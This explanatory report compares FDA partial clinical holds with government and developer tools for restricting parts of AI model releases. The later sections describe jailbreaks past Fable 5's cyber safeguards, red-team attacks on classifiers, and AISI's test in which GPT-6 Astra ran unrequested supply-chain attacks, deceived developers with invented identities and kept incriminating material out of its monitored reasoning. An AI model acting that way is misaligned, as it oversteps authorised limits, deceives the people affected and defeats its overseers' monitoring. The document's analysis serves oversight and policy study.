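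The syndrome is hard to recognize because people with advanced leukemia often have fevers and breathing trouble without it. A doctor may reasonably attribute a death to infection, and the pattern may emerge only when someone reviews several patients' records. So the first count of cases can be too low even if nobody has hidden anything.

Foghorn's separate trial of FHD-286 in uveal melanoma, an eye cancer, continued throughout. Differentiation syndrome comes from maturing leukemia cells, which patients with melanoma don't have. The FDA was right to confine the hold to the leukemia program, although it first stopped too little of the leukemia trial. It lifted the hold in June 2023.

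#### Easing a hold in stages

Avidity Biosciences developed AOC 1001 for myotonic dystrophy type 1, the muscle disease that PepGen is also trying to treat. In September 2022, the FDA stopped Avidity from enrolling new participants after one person on 4 mg/kg had a serious brain injury. Blood flow had fallen in both sides of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and bleeding had followed. The other participants could continue at their current doses and enter an extension study.

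In May 2023, the FDA eased the hold so that more people in the extension study could receive 4 mg/kg. It lifted the remaining restrictions in October 2024, just over two years after imposing them. By then Avidity had started an international Phase 3 trial.

The intermediate stage let Avidity collect more evidence at the dose that had caused the concern, from patients whose doctors already knew how they reacted to the drug. Another injury would probably have occurred among these closely watched patients. This was a cautious way to learn whether the first injury was likely to recur, but a few dozen patients are too few to rule out a rare injury. If a drug injures one person in 100, there is a 74% chance that none of 30 people will be injured (0.99³⁰).

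To ease a hold this way, the FDA must be willing to let some people take the risk before the question is settled. That was easier to justify for a disease that no approved drug could slow than it would be for a mild condition with good treatments.

### When it makes sense to hold only part

The FDA's rules leave the scope of a hold largely to judgment, but the cases suggest four conditions for holding only part of a program. These are an inference from the cases and not FDA policy:

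1. The hazard lies mainly in the part on hold.
2. Someone can observe which side of the boundary a patient, dose or trial is on.
3. Someone controls the supply of the drug across that boundary.
4. The authority can widen the hold quickly if the boundary turns out to be wrong.

FHD-286 met the first condition because its hazard, differentiation syndrome, was limited to the leukemia patients and could not occur in people with melanoma. Enrollment holds meet that condition less well, because current patients usually face much the same danger as new ones. The FDA accepts that risk so that patients who are benefiting can stay on the drug, which is justified only if the benefit is real. But in the venetoclax and pacritinib programs, patients could appear to benefit while the drug seemed to be raising their risk of death.

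The second condition is easy to meet when the boundary is a dose, a diagnosis or the date a patient joined. But if only some patients are prone to liver injury, the FDA can't hold the drug for them alone until a test can identify them. Until then, it has to use an observable substitute, such as age or heart disease, which will exclude some people who would have been safe and admit others who will be harmed.

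Even a partial hold with clear limits is of little use if the people it excludes get the drug anyway. For an unapproved drug, the sponsor controls the supply and trial staff hand it out. The FDA has less control over a drug already on the market, because the rules on trials don't apply when a doctor prescribes an approved drug for an unapproved use. When the FDA stopped enrollment in the myeloma trials of venetoclax, it had no power under those rules to stop a doctor from prescribing venetoclax to a myeloma patient outside a trial. This can lead to leakage, which is the share of the harm that a partial hold is meant to prevent but doesn't.

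The importance of speed depends on how many people are still exposed and how dangerous the drug is to them. If the risk is small and roughly constant, the expected number of injuries before the FDA widens a hold is:

expected injuries = people still exposed × monthly risk of injury × months until the wider hold

In the invented program, 108 people stay on 30 milligrams after the FDA holds the 90-milligram dose. Suppose 30 milligrams injures the liver in 1% of patients each month. The expected number of injuries is about 3.2 if the FDA takes three months to widen the hold, as it did with FHD-286, and about 0.25 if it takes a week.

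The FDA doesn't know at the start whether 30 milligrams is dangerous. If it thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it is, the expected numbers fall to about 0.65 and 0.05, which it can weigh against what 108 people would lose by stopping. A narrow hold is much easier to defend if reviewers will see new liver results every week rather than every quarter.

Widening a hold also works only if stopping the drug stops the exposure. That is true of pills, but a gene edit can't be undone, and altered immune cells may survive in the body for years. The FDA has more reason to start with a wide hold on such treatments and narrow it later, because widening a narrow hold would come too late for anyone treated in the meantime.

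## Who can already halt part of an AI release

As of December 2026, no regulator has a power over AI models that matches the FDA's partial hold, but two authorities come close. The US Commerce Department can require a license before foreigners get access to a model, at least on its own reading of export law. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict a model's supply in the European Union, and can fine the developer if it refuses. Most other government arrangements are voluntary, or provide only for reports and fines.

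The closest precedent for a partial release hold is the Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5. It covered only foreigners, but nobody could use the model for 18 days.

### An order about foreigners that stopped everyone

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

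On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter to Anthropic. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company then needed a license to export either model or to give any foreign person access to it anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the requirement applied "until further notice" and that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

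As written, the US government's directive to Anthropic was a partial release hold, since it covered two models and one class of users, defined by nationality. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

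Partial holds are workable for drugs partly because someone can observe who is on which side of the boundary. The order did not meet that condition. An internet address suggests where a person is, but it can't distinguish a French exchange student in Boston from her American roommate. Even a check that was right 99% of the time would make many mistakes. If a service had 50 million users in the United States, 2 million of them foreign nationals, the check would admit 20,000 foreigners and lock out 480,000 people entitled to use the model.

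The boundary also had little to do with the suspected danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The report concerned one capability, but the order restricted access by nationality. It cut off a Canadian who used Fable 5 for translation but did not cover an American criminal who knew how to bypass the safeguards. The department drew this kind of boundary because export law deals with who receives a technology.

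People involved in the case disagree about how serious the danger was. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the suspension prevented very little, because an attacker could use another model. But Anthropic had a strong interest in that result. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem.

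Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later answered questions in Congress about the decision. S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed the order to the government's own evaluation of the risks. He declined to confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. No other department had formally reviewed the order, and Kessler said no such review was required.

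### The more dangerous version came back first

The department eased the order in two steps. On 26 June, it sent a second letter that dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5 for recipients on an attached list. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter as allowing access for "certain trusted partners". These were US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5 stayed under the original order.

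The version with fewer safeguards therefore returned before the public version. This was reasonable, because Anthropic can check an organization against a list much more easily than it can check the nationality of millions of users. Organizations that defend power grids or hospitals also have a lot to gain from a model that finds security flaws before attackers do.

The department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its account, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, prompt warning of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

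Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that it remained unclear which changes had satisfied the department, particularly on access by foreigners. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide, so Anthropic had evidently not found a way to check users' nationality. The known technical fix was to a safeguard. A narrower order could have required that fix and left the rest of the model available, if the government had been willing to rely on the existing safeguards for a few weeks.

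Unlike a drug sponsor, Anthropic had no deadlines to hold the government to, and the first letter didn't specify the security concern. It still got its models back sooner than many drug sponsors would. But Anthropic is a large company that was already working with several federal departments, and a small developer might have waited much longer for a meeting.

### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

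The department's power over a model like Fable 5 is legally doubtful. The department relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a license if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. BIS can impose this requirement on a single company through a private notice called an "is-informed" letter.

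Both provisions apply only when something counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a Fable 5 user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's parameters or source code. Under the export regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

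BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or source code, is not an export. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown observes that the bill suggests BIS does not yet have this power.

The department's best reply is probably that access can transfer some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. This is a good argument about foreigners inside the United States but a weaker one about users abroad, because the exclusion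 is part of the rule on deemed exports.

Even if access is an export, the military-intelligence provision applies only to particular countries, but the order covered every foreigner. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which makes a ruling on them less likely.

The department has a stronger legal basis when a developer sends a model's parameters abroad, since the parameters are the technology itself. But the regulations exempt software that is already widely distributed, so the power may be weakest against open weights once they are public.

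A future control could be more precise. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control on models that have them, using an existing category for new technologies. Developers would then know the rule before releasing a model, and it would apply to Anthropic's competitors too.

### Voluntary review, with export controls in the background

No federal agency has a general power to approve AI models or delay their release. President Trump's main order on the subject, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), came ten days before the letter to Anthropic and sets up a voluntary procedure for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to attack or defend computer systems, so a model that is dangerous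 only in biology would not qualify.

A developer that takes part in the framework can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer also works with officials to choose those partners. A draft in May would have allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that an official has since described the framework as final.

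The president's order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing of AI releases. That limit applies only to that section, and another clause preserves departments' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore require Anthropic to get a license without formally violating the order.

Voluntary review can still lead to a partial release. In late June, the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of approved customers, and OpenAI did so. The company called this a short-term step and expected to release the models more widely within weeks. This acted as a hold on everyone outside one access tier, but OpenAI had no order to appeal and could formally have refused.

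Refusing might have hurt a company. When a member of Congress asked what would happen if the next developer didn't cooperate, Kessler replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. Companies had good reason to take him seriously after the Fable 5 order.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and cannot stop a release itself. But Kessler named CAISI as the part of the department that assesses such risks, so its findings can support an export order. A developer that shares a model early may get a warning in time to fix a problem, or may give the department grounds for an order.

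As a customer, the government can also restrict who uses a model. In February 2026, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to provide a version without safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the Defense Department and its partners could no longer use Anthropic's products. The label cut off one class of users while the public kept access, but the Pentagon's objection was that Anthropic had too many safeguards for its purposes.

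#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists four layers of checks:

- controls that monitor models during training and use, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats
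- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that reviews the audits and enforces repairs

The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". A board committee could withhold a dangerous capability, but the pause would only be voluntary.

The companies have since agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would set up the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. The board committees should meet by 31 January 2027.

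The accord may matter more in court than as a direct control. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) argues that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Such a case concerns what a company has already done, so it is a slow way to deal with a dangerous release.

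### State laws that require reports

The best-known state laws on frontier models give regulators information and the power to seek fines. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new frontier models when they release them, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but the law doesn't let the state delay a release or order a developer to disable one capability.

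New York came closer to creating such a power. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in 2025, would have barred a developer from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies on published safety plans, incident reports and fines.

Another California bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let private organizations certify developers' safety measures and give certified developers some protection in lawsuits. A developer without a certificate could still release its model.

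More proposals may follow. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) counts more than 1,800 AI-related bills in 46 state legislatures by July 2026. One recent proposal is called the "AI Kill Switch Act".

### What the European Commission may restrict

The EU's AI Act contains a power much closer to a partial hold. The Commission alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating powers: to demand documents, to evaluate a model, and to seek changes to the model or its availability.

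Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the documents don't show whether its developer is obeying the Act. The Office can also investigate a systemic risk, which broadly means a danger from the most capable models that could spread widely and do serious harm in the EU. A warning from the Act's scientific panel can prompt such an investigation. The Commission can demand access to the model through its programming interface, and to its source code.

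Article 93 sets out what the Commission may then ask for. As European Commission's *Article 93* gives the text, there are three kinds of request, each available "where necessary and appropriate":

- The developer takes measures to comply with its ordinary duties under the Act, such as keeping technical documentation.
- The developer reduces a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it.
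- The developer restricts the model's availability on the market, withdraws the model or recalls it.

"Restrict" must mean something less than withdrawing the model, or the Commission wouldn't need both powers. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* gives the Act's definition of making a model available as supplying it commercially for distribution or use on the EU market, whether or not users pay. A restriction on supply could apply to only some customers or one form of access.

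Suppose an evaluation finds that a model can break into company networks when customers connect it to other software through its programming interface, but not in the chat app. The Commission could ask the developer to stop offering the interface in the EU, or to offer it only to vetted security firms, while the app stays open to everyone. It could also ask for a classifier that blocks attacks on networks. That request would fit better under the second kind, because it changes what the model does for people without changing who can use it.

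The Act is less clear about how much evidence the Commission needs to restrict a model. The second kind of request requires a serious and substantiated concern after an evaluation, but the third has no such condition of its own. A developer could reasonably argue that the Commission should need at least as much evidence to remove a model as to require a better safeguard.

If a developer doesn't comply with a request under Article 93, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, much as the FDA tries to settle a problem before it imposes a hold. Unlike in the FDA's practice, the Commission can make any safety commitments offered in the dialogue binding.

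The Commission has had these powers only since 2 August 2026, so there is little precedent for what "restrict" covers. They are mainly useful after release, because the Act doesn't require the Commission's approval before a model goes on sale. They apply only to the EU market. Data-protection authorities can also block a service in one country under privacy law.

The two AI powers differ from a clinical hold, and from each other, in several ways:

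| | FDA clinical hold | Commerce Department license letter | European Commission request under Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the authority has to find | A listed ground, such as unreasonable risk to participants | A risk that the item will reach foreign military intelligence, or a need for interim controls on emerging technology | That the measure is necessary and appropriate, plus a serious concern about systemic risk for some measures |
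| When it can act | Before or during a trial | Before or after release, if there is an export | Mainly after release |
| What it can single out | A trial, dose, arm or group of patients | A model and a class of recipients | A safeguard, and probably a class of users or form of access |
| Deadline for answering the company | 30 days after a complete response | None in the Fable 5 letter | None in Article 93 |

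If the Commission had held these powers in June and shared the US government's concern about Fable 5, it could have asked for a better classifier and left every other use alone. This would probably have taken longer, because an evaluation takes time and a developer normally has at least ten working days to comment before the Commission takes a measure, unless the matter is urgent. The Commerce Department acted three days after the launch, using a power that let it choose who could use the model but was poorly suited to limiting what they could use it for.

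## Holding back one capability of an AI model

The Commerce Department's order restricted who could use Fable 5, although the reported danger lay in one kind of help the model could give. Developers already choose to withhold particular kinds of help, and they can do so at several stages, from selecting the training data to deciding what software the finished model may operate. Some methods aim to leave the model without the ability, while others only block its use.

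### Five ways to withhold one kind of help

Suppose a developer wants a model that helps people write software but doesn't help them break into networks.

A developer could begin by filtering documents about attacking networks out of the text a model learns from. If this works, the model lacks the ability, and no wording of a request will bring it out for anyone, including a hospital's security team. Filtering suits specialist knowledge that appears in few documents. Hacking is harder to filter out because it grows out of general programming skill, which the developer wants to keep. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's first warning that its Astra model might be dangerous, reported advances in coding and cybersecurity together. A filtered model may also be able to use the missing facts if a user supplies a document that contains them.

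After training, the developer can attempt unlearning, which means adjusting the model's parameters until it does badly on questions about the unwanted subject, while checking that it still does well on others. The developer will find it hard to tell whether the ability is gone or only hidden, because the model gives wrong answers either way. Unlearning can also damage related knowledge. For example, a model that can no longer explain how attackers enter a network may be worse at explaining how to keep them out.

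Refusal training and classifiers both leave the capability in the model. In refusal training, the developer gives the model examples of requests it should decline and rewards it for declining them. Classifiers run separately from the model, so the developer can adjust them without retraining it and set them differently for different customers.

The last method is to withhold tools. A model alone only produces text, and needs tools to run a program or connect to another computer. Without code execution, it can write an attack program but can't run it to find and fix errors. It also can't test code for ordinary programmers. Withholding tools does little if customers can connect the model to their own.

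| Method | Is the ability absent or blocked? | Main cost to legitimate users | When the developer can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Absent, if the filter catches enough | Nobody has the ability, even for defense | Before training |
| Unlearning | Hard to tell | Weaker knowledge of related subjects | After training |
| Refusal training | Blocked | Refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous | After training |
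| Classifiers | Blocked | False alarms and interrupted work | At any time, on the developer's servers |
| Withholding tools | Partly absent | No automatic testing of code | At any time, for the developer's own tools |

Timing limits what a regulator could ask for. If the regulator discovered a danger a week before release, it could reasonably demand a better classifier, but filtering the training data would require training a new model.

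### How well refusals and classifiers work

Refusal training can have very little effect on ordinary users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a test of harmful requests in 16 subject areas and seven languages. Without further instructions, the model gave some harmful help in 5.3% of cases. With the standing instructions from Anthropic's chat app, the figure fell to 0.5%. Needless refusals of sensitive but harmless requests rose from zero to 0.34%. Both tests excluded the classifiers.

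Refusals are less reliable when people are trying to get past them. A jailbreak is a prompt or other technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests, compared with 41% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But a determined attacker will try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is 59% (1 − 0.915¹⁰). This is not an estimate of what happens in ordinary use, because real attempts aren't independent and the test used prompts that other models had designed to defeat refusals. The risk from repeated attempts still explains why developers add further layers of safeguards.

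Classifiers tend to disrupt legitimate use more. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, 100 of them part of an attack. If its classifier catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it stops 99 dangerous requests and 9,999 harmless ones. The developer can make the classifier less sensitive, but then it will probably miss more attacks.

Each layer's share of the blocking varies between products. OpenAI measures how often a model completes requests for advanced cybersecurity work, such as developing a chain of exploits (code that uses software flaws to do things the software should prevent). According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with all its safeguards and 2% without its system-level guardrails. Because removing this outer layer barely changed the rate, the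 model's training must account for nearly all the blocking on this measure.

On the same test, GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95% of requests. OpenAI built that model on Sol, with extra training to improve some cyber skills and reduce refusals. The Next Web reports a score of 57.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber. The test measures how often a model completes a request, so the higher score may reflect added skill as well as fewer refusals. Even so, further training turned Sol, which almost never helped with this work, into a model that almost always did.

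The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

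### One model released under two names

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Like Fable 5 and Mythos 5, they are the same model with different safeguards. The public version, Fable 5.1, blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks for vetted users. No authority ordered Anthropic to separate the two versions.

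Fable 5.1 handles dangerous cyber requests in two stages. A simple detector called a probe monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A second AI model then examines the flagged conversations, and its result and the probe's together determine whether to block them. This way, the developer doesn't have to run the slower second check on unrelated requests.

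On most services, a blocked request then goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described the same arrangement for Fable 5 in June. The user still gets a response, but only as much help as Opus 4.8 will give. Anthropic found that the classifiers triggered consistently across all its tests of cyber capability, and concluded that Fable 5.1 performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks and gives an attacker no additional help.

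This conclusion holds only while the classifiers work, so Anthropic had outsiders attack them. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions its testers produced an exploit for a publicly documented flaw, but this took a lot of manual work, and the critical steps came from elsewhere. Another company, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to try 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful information on two.

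These results are encouraging, but Anthropic summarized them itself, and a few dozen hours of testing is very little compared with what millions of users can try. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin, partly because it doesn't expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust, so Fable 5.1 still blocks some harmless work. It produces fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch but more than Claude Opus 5, a less capable model in the same family.

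Anthropic also sells the withheld ability in a narrower form. Mythos 5.1 powers Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. Any customer on Anthropic's enterprise plan can use the product and benefit from the model's skill at finding flaws, but they can't use the model for whatever task they like.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced a similar choice with Astra, a model it considered more dangerous than any it had released. The company's Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks, has a High level and a Critical level for cyber capability. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that it had, making Astra the company's first model at that level.

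A model is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

Part of the evidence came from a test on 20 recently disclosed flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Under expert supervision, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a separate set of 22 challenges, based on the kinds of software that confine AI agents (models that carry out tasks using tools). Astra succeeded on ten and Sol on one.

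OpenAI delayed the model but did not withhold it entirely. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release had slipped by some weeks, partly because OpenAI paused its work after its own agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July during a cyber evaluation. The rollout began on 3 September. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the broadly released version can review code for security problems and fix them, but refuses more advanced requests such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit. Initially, only a small group of testers had access to the more advanced abilities.

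The public version of Astra combines trained refusals, classifiers and later checks for misuse. It also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The ability remains in the model's parameters, so OpenAI also has to protect its own copies, for example with encryption.

The checks interrupt legitimate users' work. They may slow or stop defensive security work, and sometimes long tasks with no obvious connection to security. OpenAI expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wants. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that people using ChatGPT or the company's coding product may get a chance to review a flagged action. If software connects through the programming interface, the task stops. A company that runs an overnight job through that interface might find in the morning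 that it ended after ten minutes.

### An attack that nobody requested

AISI tested Astra before its public release, with the cyber classifiers switched off. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the test ran in an isolated environment without internet access. AISI wanted to know whether the model would stay within the limits of a security test, and watched especially for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that others later install.

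Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, although the targets were outside the scope of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. In the simulation, Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

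It often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automated.

OpenAI had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the two models. It had built a test around the Hugging Face attack, to see whether a model given very hard tasks would try to break into surrounding systems instead of solving them. Neither developer nor institute relied on working safeguards to stop the models in these tests:

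| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attempts to break into surrounding systems | 56% | 0% |
| AISI: completed supply-chain attacks outside the scope | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Both results can be correct, because a model may stay within limits in one situation and break them in another. OpenAI designed its test around a failure it already knew about, and AISI found a different one. Before AISI published, OpenAI had added a warning to its system card that seeing no failures in testing does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. A regulator that relied only on OpenAI's test would have concluded that Astra was the safer model.

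AISI's result shows that Astra still had the ability to carry out this kind of attack and, in some conditions, used it without being asked. A hold that only forbids the model to help users with attacks would not cover unrequested attacks. OpenAI treats misuse by people and unauthorized action by the model as separate risks. Drug regulators don't have to deal with the second risk, because a drug can't take unauthorized actions.

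AISI chose a situation that might provoke this behavior and switched off safeguards that OpenAI designed to block it, so the 29.2% figure does not measure how often the released product attacks anyone. The model may also have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. AISI still thinks Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. AISI's *Incident Report* gives some reason to take that possibility seriously, since it describes agents in one of the institute's cyber evaluations acting without permission against real people and organizations.

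For the released product, the rough calculation is:

chance of a completed attack = chance that the model would carry it out unblocked × chance that the safeguards miss it

If the safeguards stopped 99% of attacks, the 29.2% figure would fall to about 0.3% in the same situation. But to keep the risk at Sol's level, Astra's safeguards could miss only about a fifth as many attacks as Sol's do (6.3 ÷ 29.2), and the test doesn't show whether they meet that limit.

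OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task that looks unauthorized. Its research suggests that monitoring the written reasoning alone is not enough, because Astra can sometimes keep incriminating material out of it. In one test, a monitor that also had access to the model's actions caught every successful attack.

OpenAI held back the whole of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Punto Informatico connects the suspended launch with the same concern about unauthorized attacks. Blocking cyber requests is a reasonable response to users who want help with hacking, but it is a much weaker safeguard if the model might overstep its instructions during an ordinary task, because the hazard then extends beyond the part on hold.

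### Why a capability is harder to cap than a dose

The fallback from Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8 is the closest of these cases to a dose cap. It limits cyber help to roughly what a weaker model already provides. Opus 4.8 gives the developer a reference point, as a safe dose in animals does for a drug trial. The comparison holds only if this level of help is acceptable and the developer can measure how much more the new model would give.

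Cyber capability is hard to measure because it has no unit like the milligram. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript software into exploits. OpenAI thinks the score may be too high because in one task the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw and succeeded by using a different one it recalled from its training.

A model's test score can understate its ability if it refuses some questions. On 60 multiple-choice questions about practical problems in making biological weapons, Astra scored 63%, below the experts' 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score was 90%. The true figure is probably between the two, and the choice of method determines whether the model passes the expert threshold. A regulator that tested only the public version could mistake refusals for a lack of ability.

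The companies also use different scales. Anthropic puts Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two tiers of cyber risk, and says the model is getting closer to the higher tier but has not yet shown novel offensive capability. OpenAI puts Astra at Critical. These labels may reflect a real difference between the models, but the two policies have no shared definition of risk levels, unlike drug doses, which laboratories measure in the same units.

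The harder problem is dual use, meaning the same help can serve good or bad purposes. A hospital's security team and a criminal may run the same search for flaws in the hospital's software. When the FDA caps a dose, the quantity it limits is closely related to the harm, but with an AI model's help, much of the harm depends on what someone does with a correct answer.

Developers therefore choose boundaries they can observe. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, the readable text that programmers write, but not in compiled binaries, the form that computers run. This rule is sensible because defenders usually have the source code of their own systems, while attackers often have only the binary. But anyone, including criminals, can read open-source code, and a defender may need to examine an old program whose source code has been lost. The FDA has a similar difficulty when it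 uses age or heart disease as a proxy for a vulnerability it can't test for.

The boundary can also move between versions. Fable 5.1 permits a kind of search that Fable 5, released less than three months earlier, restricted. OpenAI sets the limit at a later stage, after someone has found a flaw, by refusing to write proof-of-concept exploits. Defenders also write such exploits, for example to check that a repair works.

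Anthropic's tests with the safeguards off give some support to a limit at that later stage:

| Result | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials that found a flaw in open-source software | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| Trials in that test with the top score for exploitation | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Working exploits in 250 attempts on an old version of Firefox | 131 | 221 | 245 |

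The three models find flaws about equally often, but the Mythos models are much better at turning them into attacks. Blocking exploitation would therefore remove most of the new danger while still letting defenders use the models to find and repair flaws. However, the Firefox test left out some of the browser's normal protections, so not all of these exploits would work on an ordinary user's computer. An attacker who can write exploits without help could still use a flaw that a model found for a defender.

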